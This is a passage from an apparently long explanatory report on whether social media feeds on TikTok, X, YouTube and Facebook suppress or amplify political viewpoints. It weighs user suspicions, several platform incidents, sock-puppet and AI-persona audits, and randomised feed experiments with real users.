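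Users then work on these theories together. Daniel Delmonaco and colleagues (2024) surveyed and interviewed social media users from marginalised groups for *"What are you doing, TikTok?"* and found that they pooled observations, proposed explanations and tested these on each other's accounts. Some concluded that platforms were deliberately suppressing people like them, and changed what they posted to avoid it. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* describes similar findings from other studies, in which TikTok creators suspected they were penalised for marginalised identities as well as for unpopular politics. It also notes that users treated a gap in views between two comparable posts as definitive proof, even though ordinary ranking can produce such gaps.

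A company's denial gives users little reason to change their minds in either direction, because the company would issue it whether or not it was suppressing their views. Kelley Cotter (2023), who studied Instagram influencers in *"Shadowbanning is not a thing"*, uses "black box gaslighting" to describe a platform relying on its privileged knowledge of its own system to make users doubt what they have observed. Cotter's complaint has force because "shadowban" has two meanings.

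Reddit's administrators do shadowban accounts and remove posts without telling their authors, and the site has a community where people ask whether this has happened to them. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023), a study of how false suspicions arise, counted 94,173 suspicions from 52,539 users in that community. The researchers also asked people why they had become suspicious. Only 5.5% said it was because they had written something controversial or antagonistic, and that was the most common reason involving their own conduct. This suggests that people seldom become suspicious because they think they said something risky. More probably, they first notice that nobody is responding and then look for a cause.

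### A hundred thousand convincing stories

Reach varies so much that posts often get little response. Suppose an author usually gets about 500 views, has one lucky post that gets 20,000, and then writes about abortion and gets 600. That is 97% fewer views than the lucky post got, but still more than the author usually gets. People tend to remember their best posts, and the post that follows a very good one will usually do worse whatever it is about.

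Suppose that 10 million people post about politics in a given month, that the platform suppresses none of them, and that 1% see their reach fall sharply straight afterwards for unrelated reasons. Those 100,000 people would each have a convincing story of political suppression and could produce a screenshot of the drop in views. If they divide evenly between left and right, there would be 50,000 such people on each side.

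It would be wrong to say that the fall in reach is no evidence at all. If suppression always causes a fall, and other things cause one only 1% of the time, then a fall is a hundred times as likely for a suppressed user as for anybody else. How much that proves depends on how common suppression was to begin with:

| Users the platform suppresses, out of 10 million | Others whose reach falls anyway | Chance that a user whose reach fell was suppressed |
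|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 92% |

The user's screenshot is identical in every row, so it can't show which row applies. That depends on how many people the platform suppresses, which is what is in dispute. The first two rows would also look almost the same to the public, with 100,000 complaints in one and 100,990 in the other.

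Someone who posts about politics every week faces the 1% risk 52 times a year. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one such collapse in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. So many regular political posters should expect this to happen to them eventually, even on a platform that treats them fairly.

Reach also collapses for nonpolitical posts, such as pictures of cats, but few people attribute this to bias against the subject. Stories about those collapses don't spread, whereas a post that reads "they're hiding my tweets about the border" gives sympathetic readers a reason to reply and repost, and a ranking algorithm that rewards replies may well show it to more people. Users who compare experiences therefore see a selected sample that overrepresents political cases. Counting complaints can't correct for this; that requires a statistical comparison between political posts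 and similar posts about other things.

### Why both sides see hostility

People who see the same material can disagree about which side it favours. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated this in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). They showed 144 Stanford University students the same American television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in refugee camps in Beirut. Some were pro-Israeli, some were pro-Arab, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views.

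Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in Israel's favour. Neutral students' ratings fell in between. Pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16% as favourable. Each partisan group also expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against its own side.

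In the hostile media effect, committed people on opposite sides each perceive the same coverage as biased against them. The effect explains how accusations from left and right can both be sincere, but it doesn't show that the coverage was neutral, since one side could have been right about the direction of the bias. A company is therefore mistaken to cite complaints from both sides as proof of its fairness, because a feed with a strong tilt would also draw complaints from both.

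Every student in the experiment watched the same tape, but users of X have different feeds. If two users disagree about the platform, it might be because the platform has treated them differently.

Moderation is closer to the experiment, because people can all judge the same decision. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (2023), Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts asked Americans about removing false headlines from social media. Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call its removal censorship. The parties disagreed about whether such removals are legitimate, not about whom the platform was targeting, so this isn't quite a test of the hostile media effect. But it does bear on Pew's results, because if Republicans apply the word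 "censorship" to more of what platforms openly do, more of them will say that platforms censor, even if both parties have the same beliefs about the facts.

Vogels and colleagues found a similar split over fact-check labels in 2020, soon after Twitter had labelled some of Trump's tweets as misleading. In their survey, 73% of Democrats approved of labelling elected officials' inaccurate posts, compared with 27% of Republicans. Of those who approved, 54% had at least a fair amount of confidence that the companies would choose the right posts to label, compared with 9% of those who disapproved. Conservative Republicans, the group most convinced that censorship was happening, were also the least likely to approve, at 21%.

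### Four cases in which users had something to go on

Still, users can be right to suspect suppression. Platforms limit posts in secret, owners interfere, and automated systems make bad mistakes.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, he gave selected journalists access to its internal records. In December 2022 one of them, Bari Weiss, published screenshots of the tool that staff used to manage accounts. The screenshots showed that Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who had opposed Covid lockdowns, was on a "Trends Blacklist", the right-wing commentator Dan Bongino was on a "Search Blacklist", and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had a label reading "Do Not Amplify". Twitter had said in 2018 that it did not shadowban, which it defined as making posts undiscoverable to everyone except their author.

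The screenshots proved that Twitter limited the visibility of particular accounts without telling their owners, which counts as shadowbanning in the wider sense. Those users had been right about that. The screenshots don't establish that Twitter imposed the limits because of the users' politics, although Weiss and many readers concluded that it had. They don't show the reason for each label, and they cover only accounts selected because journalists found them interesting. Showing a political pattern would require counting how many left-wing and right-wing accounts had the same labels and comparing the two groups' conduct.

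In February 2023 many Twitter users found their For You feed full of posts by Elon Musk, which most of them had not asked for. Casey Newton and Zoë Schiffer reported in the newsletter *Platformer* that Musk had been annoyed when his tweet about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden. According to their report, engineers then worked through the night and multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000.

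Anyone with an account could see the flood of Musk's posts, but the claims about the multiplier and the motive come from *Platformer*'s unnamed sources inside the company. Musk denied that his posts had been boosted above normal levels. If the report is right, one person could have the ranking changed for his own benefit within days. A boost for an owner who posts about politics as often as Musk does would have political effects, even though it isn't a rule favouring conservatives.

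**TikTok under new owners, 2026.** This time most of the complaints came from the left. In January 2026 a joint venture took control of TikTok's American business. Its main investors included Oracle, the software company co-founded by Larry Ellison, an ally of Trump. Within days, users reported that their videos criticising Trump or immigration raids got no views, and that they couldn't send the name "Epstein" in private messages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, which it said had caused faults across the app, including view counts that wrongly showed zero.

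The change of ownership and the faults were both real, but users alleged that the new owners had caused the faults on purpose or used them as cover. An outage during a week of intense political news will affect many political videos even if it is accidental, and the people who posted them will readily suspect the new owners. The way to separate the two explanations is to check whether videos on other subjects, posted at the same hours, were affected as much. Neither the complaints nor the company's statement includes this comparison.

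Facebook briefly took down a video that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had posted on 23 July 2026. *Algorithms under scanner* (Singh, 2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, conceded that its automated moderation had made a mistake. People familiar with Meta's explanation said that a filter for fake or edited media had wrongly flagged the video. Users in India who tried to watch it saw messages about a legal request or harmful AI-generated content, but neither applied to the video, which was an official address.

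The removal and the error are therefore beyond dispute, but it isn't clear that politics played any part. A filter that can't recognise a genuine video of a head of government would explain the removal at least as well. Members of a parliamentary committee nevertheless questioned Meta about possible bias on 3 August, then turned to a separate subject, the reach of political groups. Established parties had reached about 23 million people, while some newer groups linked to protests and special causes had reached 27 million. The chairman, Nishikant Dubey, who belongs to Modi's party, suggested that the platform's rules might favour newer or more provocative content.

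That claim about ranking might be true, but a faulty deepfake filter is no evidence for it. The reach figures don't establish it either without a baseline, such as how often each group posted and how many followers it already had. The committee and the government more usefully asked for a complete technical record of the removal, from when Meta's systems first flagged the video until it went back up. Lawmakers also wanted to know who had approved the decision and whether prominent accounts get a human review.

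## Audits with test accounts

A user who suspects TikTok of favouring one party can see only their own feed. Researchers can open dozens of test accounts, also called sock puppets, give some a left-wing history and others a right-wing one, and compare what TikTok shows each account. This is a black-box audit, which tests a system through its inputs and outputs, without access to its code or data.

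### How an audit works: TikTok in 2024

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok's For You feed treated Democrats and Republicans alike during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their study, published in *Nature* as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, followed steps typical of audits with test accounts.

The team began by creating accounts. Every week from late April to early November 2024 it set up 21 of them on 21 phones and made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. As the team recounts in *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, it ran its own servers to disguise the phones' location, because TikTok might have recognised a commercial service, and it wiped every phone at the end of the week. Over 27 weeks that came to 567 attempts, of which 323 produced usable data. Others failed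 because a phone lost its connection or TikTok flagged the account as a bot. (The Texas phones were offline for weeks in late July and August, just after Joe Biden left the race, so the data are thin for an unusual part of the campaign.)

A new account has no political history, so each one watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party. The team chose 54 channels and matched the Democratic and Republican ones by followers and likes, so that neither side's material was more popular.

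For the next six days, each account scrolled through For You and watched whatever appeared. Together the accounts collected more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models used the videos' transcripts to label the political videos by party and by whether they supported or attacked that party. The team checked the labels against human judgments.

In the last step, the team used the two groups of accounts as baselines for each other. In effect, they assumed that a neutral feed would show Republican accounts as much from their own side as it showed Democratic accounts from theirs.

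In fact, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, and most of that consisted of attacks on Democrats, not praise of Republicans. Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts. The gap was concentrated among Republican channels with a large reach. For Democratic accounts the opposing material was mainly about immigration, crime and foreign policy, and for Republican accounts it was mainly about abortion. (None of this means that Democratic accounts saw mostly Republican videos. The percentages compare one group of accounts with the other.)

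The team tested whether Republican videos were simply more popular by building 48 statistical models of how large the skew would be if it depended only on likes, comments, shares and follower counts. The real skew was substantially larger than every model's estimate. That rules out a simple popularity effect, but the models leave out watch time, which outsiders can't normally see and which probably matters a great deal on TikTok. If attacks on Democrats hold viewers to the end more often than attacks on Republicans do, a feed that rewards watch time would show more of them, even if both get the same number of likes.

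The choice of channels may also have contributed. The Republican channels tended to belong to independent creators, and the Democratic ones more often to politicians in office. TikTok may therefore have matched the Republican accounts with online commentators and the Democratic accounts with official speeches. If there are many more commentators than officials, the Republican accounts would get more of what they had watched, whatever its politics. The team acknowledges this imbalance as a limitation.

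The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely to report seeing pro-Trump videos and positive content about their own side, and Democrats didn't report the equivalent. People's impressions of their feeds are weak evidence. But committed partisans tend to overestimate hostility toward their side, so Republicans who describe a friendly feed are somewhat more believable than those who complain of a hostile one.

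### X after the election, with language models as users

The TikTok accounts watched every video to the end, so they couldn't signal dislike. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to make test accounts behave more like people by using a language model to choose their reactions.

The researchers wrote 14 personas, eight leaning left and six leaning right, based on census data and Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. One was a white Hispanic man in Nevada, aged 30 to 49, who had finished high school and belonged to Pew's "Faith and Flag Conservatives" group. For each post on the screen, the software sent GPT-4o the post and the persona's description, and the model chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post.

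Morosini and colleagues planned to run 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in all. Many failed X's verification during creation, and 826 ran. These accounts browsed X from 5 to 28 November 2024 and recorded over 200,000 post views. Each had four sessions a day on the For You feed and four on the Following feed. The team treats the Following feed as chronological and uses it as the baseline for measuring amplification.

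| Type of post | Amplification for left-leaning accounts | Amplification for right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Liberals got over 22% more conservative posts, whereas a system that gives people what they like would show them fewer. Such ordinary personalisation could still produce the first two figures in the right-hand column, because it would show conservatives more conservative posts and fewer liberal ones. Morosini and colleagues conclude that the pattern looks like a general tilt towards right-leaning content and not a match with each user's views. Across all accounts, right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed, and the For You feed raised that share by 23.3%, or about three and a half extra posts in every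 hundred.

The agents did not behave much like people. They opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, liked 6%, and followed an author only 13 times in more than 240,000 decisions. They were instructed to react to at least one post in five. The timing suggests that this behavior did not cause the skew, even though opening the replies under right-wing posts could lead X to show a left-leaning agent more of them. Amplification of right-leaning posts was already about 30% on the accounts' first day, when they had hardly any history, and it later fell slightly.

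A bigger worry is that the baseline may already reflect bias in X's suggestions. Before the experiment, each agent chose whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested. The resulting Following feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although most personas leaned left. If X's suggestions were tilted to the right, measuring from this baseline would miss that tilt. The imbalance could also be explained by left-wing posts being mislabelled as neutral.

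For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and the audit took place just after Donald Trump won an election. Any surplus of right-wing posts on X that month could have reached left-leaning accounts through For You, even if the ranking formula did not factor in politics. Morosini and colleagues accept that they measured the whole effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone.

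### Changing one attribute at a time

The personas were designed for a separate test in the same experiment. Real users who get different feeds usually differ both in who they are and in what they do. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old like different posts, so a difference between their feeds doesn't show that X took age into account.

Morosini and colleagues separated the two by giving many accounts the same persona and changing one thing that X could see. The conservative from Nevada had a baseline group of 20 accounts. Another 20 connected through internet addresses in Texas, 20 gave birth dates that made them at least 65, and 20 had women's names. (These are the planned numbers.) GPT-4o received the original description in every case, so it went on reacting as a man from Nevada in his thirties or forties. The effect of the change is

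Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where Y is some measure of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, s₀ and s₁ are the original and changed attribute, π is the persona's way of reacting, and E means the average over accounts. Because π is the same in both terms, a constant bias in GPT-4o's reactions cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in the comparison of For You with Following, because the agents' reactions may affect the two feeds differently.

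Averaged over all personas, the changes made almost no difference. Two of 18 effects looked significant, but neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 13. In a joint test, the effects varied more than chance would explain for every type of content. The same change sometimes raised exposure for one persona and lowered it for another, so an audit that reports only averages could miss these effects.

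The test varied age, gender and location but not politics, so it provides no direct evidence about political bias. The method would be hard to extend to politics. X asks users for their birth date but has to infer their politics from behaviour, and accounts that behave identically would give it little basis for telling their politics apart. Auditors could put a party slogan in half the accounts' profiles, but that would show only how X responds to slogans.

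### Two other audits of X

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, by Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara, covers six weeks around the same election. The researchers ran 120 accounts in four groups of 30. One group followed left-leaning media and Democratic politicians, one followed right-leaning media and Republican politicians, one followed a balanced mix, and one followed nobody. The researchers collected 9.79 million posts through these accounts, which never liked or opened anything.

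The accounts that followed nobody saw more content from the right. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning ones had 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%, a smaller gap. An account that follows nobody has no chronological feed to serve as a baseline, so calling this a bias assumes that the two sides should have had equal shares.

Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts each saw more from their own side, and less from the other, than balanced accounts did. Morosini and colleagues found that left-leaning accounts got extra right-wing posts, but they compared the For You feed with the Following feed, so the two audits could both be right. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 10% of a left-leaning account's Following feed, 12% of its For You feed, and 20% of a balanced account's For You feed. The share in the left-leaning account's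 For You feed is then 20% higher than in its Following feed, but 40% lower than in the balanced account's For You feed.

*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* used just two accounts, run for four weeks in January 2025. Both followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties, and saved the top 35 posts every half hour. The table shows each party's share of the posts German politicians wrote and its share of the politicians' posts that appeared in For You. The last column applies the amplification formula to those shares.

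| Party | Share of posts written | Share of appearances in For You | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% | about +660% |
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | +149% |
| CDU (centre-right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | −27% |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | −78% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 12.5% | 1.0% | −92% |

The AfD got by far the most exposure, but the BSW got more relative to how much it posted. After the researchers accounted for engagement, posts by the BSW, the AfD and the CSU (the CDU's Bavarian sister party) still appeared more often than expected, while posts by the SPD and the Greens did not. This doesn't fit a simple tilt to the right, since the BSW is on the left and the CSU is mainstream conservative.

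Events outside the ranking system also raised the AfD's numbers. Elon Musk began to support the party publicly on 20 December 2024, and its posts drew about twice as much engagement in January as they had between mid-November and mid-December. The adjustment for engagement would remove most of that effect. Removing it makes sense in a study of how X ranks posts, but not in a study of how much X's owner influences what people see.

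### YouTube, where the skew ran left

Several of the researchers behind the TikTok audit had previously studied YouTube and found the opposite skew, which makes it harder to accuse them of looking for a particular answer. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) used 360 accounts, divided into six groups from far left to far right, in the winter of 2022–23.

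Only 3% of the videos that YouTube recommended to new accounts were about news and politics. Of those, 51% were from the centre, 42% from the left and 6% from the right. Each account then watched 30 videos from its group's part of the political spectrum, followed by 30 from another part. The researchers counted how many videos from the second set it took before that kind outnumbered the first in the recommendations. For accounts with a right-wing history, recommendations switched to the left after one left-wing video, but 30 right-wing videos weren't enough to switch a left-wing account's recommendations to the right. Switching from far right to far left took 2 videos, and the reverse took 29.

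The political labels came from earlier research that had classed late-night talk shows as left-wing, but those shows are popular entertainment that YouTube might recommend to almost anyone. An account that switched to the "left" after a single video may therefore have been getting many recommendations for comedy. This wouldn't affect the figures for new accounts, which cover only videos that YouTube files under news and politics.

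The supply of videos was unequal too. The researchers' collection of 11.5 million labelled videos included more from the left than from the right, and the left's videos had more views than any other group's. Recommendations still leaned left after the researchers adjusted for the number of videos in each group, but a system that favours widely watched videos could cause some of that lean. Supply doesn't explain the difference between the extremes, since the far right had both more videos and more views than the far left. A YouTube policy against extremist content might explain it, if the policy happened to affect the far right more. The researchers checked for false news stories and found hardly any in any group, but that check wouldn't detect videos that YouTube limits for other reasons, such as hatefulness.

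In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger audit, using 100,000 test accounts to examine whether YouTube recommends like-minded, extreme or problematic videos. YouTube recommended like-minded videos to partisans. As accounts followed the recommendations further, a growing share came from conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. YouTube could well have pulled accounts towards the left overall while also leading some right-leaning ones to worse channels.

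### Where the method is weak

The campaign group Global Witness used test accounts to audit TikTok's feed around elections in Romania, Poland and Germany. Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025) reports TikTok's response that the group had used between three and nine accounts, that its method was flawed, and that the results did not reflect how the recommendation system works.

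TikTok has an obvious interest in saying so, but it has a point about numbers. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts that did exactly the same things and found that the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only about 10% on average. With so much randomness, three accounts on each side could easily differ by luck. The objection has less force against 323 runs over 27 weeks. It also matters less on X if feeds there are steadier, as the German audit suggests, since its two accounts had nearly identical feeds. (They still represent only one kind of user, and a rather odd one who follows 64 politicians from eight parties.)

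Results also go out of date. Mosnar and colleagues repeated audits from about three years earlier, in which the feeds of similar accounts had overlapped by 35% and following a creator had influenced the feed most. By early 2025, watching a video had the most influence. Some of their findings also changed completely when they switched from one reasonable way of measuring the feed to another.

If watch time counts for so much, accounts that finish every video imitate people poorly. A real Democrat might swipe away from an attack on Kamala Harris after two seconds. The Democratic test accounts in the 2024 TikTok audit watched such videos to the end, which TikTok could treat as a sign of interest. The Republican accounts also finished every video and still saw fewer attacks on their own party, so this can't be the whole explanation. But finishing every video may have enlarged a small difference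 in what was available.

Sometimes a platform doesn't register a test account's intended politics, and an auditor who doesn't check for this can wrongly report that the platform ignores politics. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) first had accounts passively watch many partisan videos, but this changed their recommendations too little. They then had the accounts search for partisan channels before watching, and 17 out of 20 passed a check that the feed matched the intended politics. Mosnar and colleagues used European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts, and most of the likes and follows they had made through the website were missing.

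Real users also leave traces elsewhere on the web. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) describes a way to test whether these traces affect YouTube's recommendations. The researchers use fresh browsers that aren't logged in to Google to open 20 articles from one category of news site, and compare the recommendations before and after. If the recommendations differ, audits using test accounts with no browsing history leave out something that shapes real people's feeds.

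Auditors have too many posts to label by hand, so they rely on software, which introduces errors. Yan and Wu found that GPT-4o's labels for political comments matched human labels 84% of the time. Errors that affect both sides equally mostly make the result less precise, but errors that affect one side more can make a balanced feed look skewed. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 left-wing and 1,000 right-wing videos, and the model mislabels 15% of the left-wing ones as neutral but only 5% of the right-wing ones. It will count 850 left-wing and 950 right-wing videos, giving the right a 12% lead, which is about the size of the main TikTok result. The TikTok team checked three models against people, which makes such an error less likely, but the models were given only transcripts, so they missed messages in pictures or tone of voice.

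A later audit of TikTok shows how unstable the results can be. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran accounts with one-sided political interests in September 2025 and found no significant difference in how TikTok treated the two sides. In January 2026 they ran four accounts that watched and liked videos from both sides equally, and these accounts received mainly videos opposed to the right. On a scale from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour), the feeds scored between about −0.7 and −0.8. On a straightforward reading, 85% to 90% of the political videos were against the right.

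The right-leaning skew of 2024 may have disappeared, or the news may have changed. Trump was now in office, and governing parties tend to attract criticism. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the result. January 2026 was also when TikTok's American business changed hands and users accused it of hiding videos critical of Trump. Feeds full of such videos would count against the accusation, but four accounts are very few, and the researchers don't say whether they ran them before or after the sale.

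All these audits used new accounts and most lasted a few weeks, so they can't show what happens to someone who has used a platform for years. Long audits are difficult because platforms try to remove automated accounts. TikTok banned accounts in Italy so quickly that Mosnar and colleagues couldn't run their audit there, and its stricter bot detection after 11 November 2024 prevented the *Nature* team from studying the weeks after the election. Platforms have good reason to remove automated accounts, because the same tools would catch a foreign influence campaign.

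Automated accounts can also breach a platform's terms of service. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge this for TikTok but argue that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets transparency, risk and data-access duties for online platforms, permits such accounts for research into systemic risks. Morosini and colleagues relied on an American court decision and took advice from a law clinic. Even if the researchers are right about the law, the platform can close their accounts, so they have to disguise them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it treats accounts it suspects of being automated differently from ordinary ones.

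### Which tests of bias an audit can meet

Test accounts are well suited to the exposure test, which checks whether an algorithm increases one side's exposure more than the other's. The audits of X come closest to showing such a difference. Three audits using different accounts and baselines found some kind of advantage for right-leaning content between October 2024 and January 2025, although in Germany a left-wing party gained as well. The evidence on TikTok is strong for 2024 but doesn't apply to 2026. On YouTube, the evidence points to a left-leaning bias in the winter of 2022–23.

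The accounts in these audits published nothing, so the audits couldn't include the matched-post test. Morosini and colleagues matched readers instead of posts. The audits also couldn't include the equal-penalty test, because a reader's feed doesn't show which posts the platform has removed or demoted.

An audit also can't meet the viewpoint-rule test, which requires showing whether a platform uses political viewpoint to decide how far a post travels. Right-leaning posts could get 25% more exposure than in a chronological feed for three different reasons. An engineer might have multiplied their scores on purpose. The company might have raised the weight of replies, and right-leaning posts happen to draw more of them. Or right-leaning authors outside the user's network might post more, so more of their posts become candidates for an algorithmic feed. A test account would record +25% in all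 three cases. Controlling for engagement can make one explanation less likely, but these controls use public totals of likes and replies. A ranking algorithm like the one X has published uses predictions about each user, which auditors can't see. The *Nature* team therefore says it can't tell whether TikTok's skew came from deliberate design, from the system's response to the videos available, or from both.

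A balanced feed doesn't prove that the company treats both sides equally. If left-leaning posts would have earned 10% more exposure because people liked them more, and the company secretly boosted right-leaning posts by 10%, the two sides would get equal exposure in the test accounts' feeds.

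## Experiments and feed data from real users

A test account has no opinions for a feed to change, and usually only a few weeks of history, so researchers have to study real users to learn how ranking affects people. They can randomly assign users to different feeds or record what users' own feeds contain, and at least one team has done both.

### Twitter's own experiment

Twitter ran the largest of these experiments. Since 2016 it had kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed as a control group, and by 2020 nearly 2 million of these accounts were active each day. Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked for Twitter, compared this group with a random 4% of the other users, who had the algorithmic feed.

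"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" compared how many people with ranked and chronological timelines saw tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The algorithm increased the reach of all the major parties, but in six of the seven countries it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. There was no significant difference in Germany.

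Holding office doesn't explain the pattern, since the Conservatives were in government in Britain and in opposition in Canada. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to what many people expected. Among American news sites linked in tweets, those on the right gained slightly more than those on the left, but the details depended on which of two organisations' ratings the team used.

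Even with Twitter's internal data, the team could not explain why the right gained more. They suggested that the reason might be differences in how parties use Twitter.

The comparison also has a flaw that affects most experiments on social networks. People in the control group still came across the algorithm's effects, because they followed people who used it. Suppose a politician's tweets would reach 100 people in the control group if Twitter had no algorithm at all, and that the algorithm doubles this to 200 in another group of the same size. Some of those 200 retweet the politician, and their retweets reach 25 more people in the control group. The researchers then compare 200 with 125 and report an amplification of 60%, when the true figure is 100%. Huszár and colleagues thought their own figures were probably too low for this reason. (Twitter had also used differences between the two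 groups to improve its ranking over the years, so the system they were measuring kept changing.)

### X in the summer of 2023

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran without X's help, which was possible because X let users choose between the algorithmic For You tab and the chronological Following tab. The polling firm YouGov recruited American users of X, asked which tab they normally used, and randomly assigned each to one of the two for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and answering a second survey, and 4,965 finished.

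Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. After adjustment for differences between users, the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by about a fifth and that of liberal posts by about 3%. It cut posts from news organisations by 58% and increased posts from political activists by 27%.

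The tilt appeared in both parties' feeds. With a switch to For You, conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of political posts for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Democrats would still have seen very few conservative posts.

The effects on attitudes came from the 1,206 of 4,965 participants who started on the chronological feed. The other three-quarters were already using the algorithmic one. The table shows how all four groups answered at the end.

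| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched to algorithmic | Started algorithmic, stayed | Started algorithmic, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republican priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
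| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |

The first row measures how much people prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm on raised this measure by 4.7 points. It also made people about 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on any of these.

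About 146 of the 580 people who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the Trump investigations unacceptable. At the rate of those who stayed on the chronological feed, it would have been about 114. The margin of error on this difference of about 32 people is wide, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage points. The researchers also asked many questions, some of which would probably show a difference by chance, so they combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift but one unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.004).

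Participants did not change parties or come to dislike the other party more. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, although the sample was too small to be certain of this. The feed apparently strengthened views people already leaned towards, and there is little sign that it converted opponents.

All of this describes X in 2023, a year before Musk endorsed Trump and well before X introduced the ranking system it uses in 2026. It can't show whether the current For You feed has the same tilt or effects.

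### Why switching off changed nothing

A small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect in the last two columns of the table. Those groups had 3,759 people in total, three times as many as the other two, so a five-point fall would have been easy to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Someone using For You comes across unfamiliar accounts and starts following a few. By the end of the summer, participants who had switched to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who had stayed on the chronological one. They also followed more political activists, and conservative activists accounted for the whole increase.

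Once a user follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed. The researchers therefore compared the two groups' chronological feeds. The feeds of people who had spent the summer on For You contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Anyone who then turned the algorithm off would keep seeing these posts.

The table offers some support for this. After seven weeks, people who had switched to For You gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along (42.5 and 43.3 on Republican priorities, for instance). That is roughly what one would expect if a feed has most of its influence early and that influence lasts.

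The explanation isn't proved, though. Data on followed accounts were available for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. People who started on that feed were also unusual, because they had switched away from the default, For You. They were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but people who want control over their feeds might also react differently to losing it, and no survey question measured that. A cleaner test would assign new users to either feed at random, then switch half of each group some months later.

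If the explanation is right, real users' chronological feeds already contain some of the algorithm's tilt, as do those of test accounts that chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. This makes them a weak baseline, so most figures for amplification on X are probably too low.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the experiment on X, the best evidence on attitudes came from Meta. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with the company to replace some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. In 2023, they reported that the change substantially altered the political content of users' feeds and reduced their engagement with the platforms, but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

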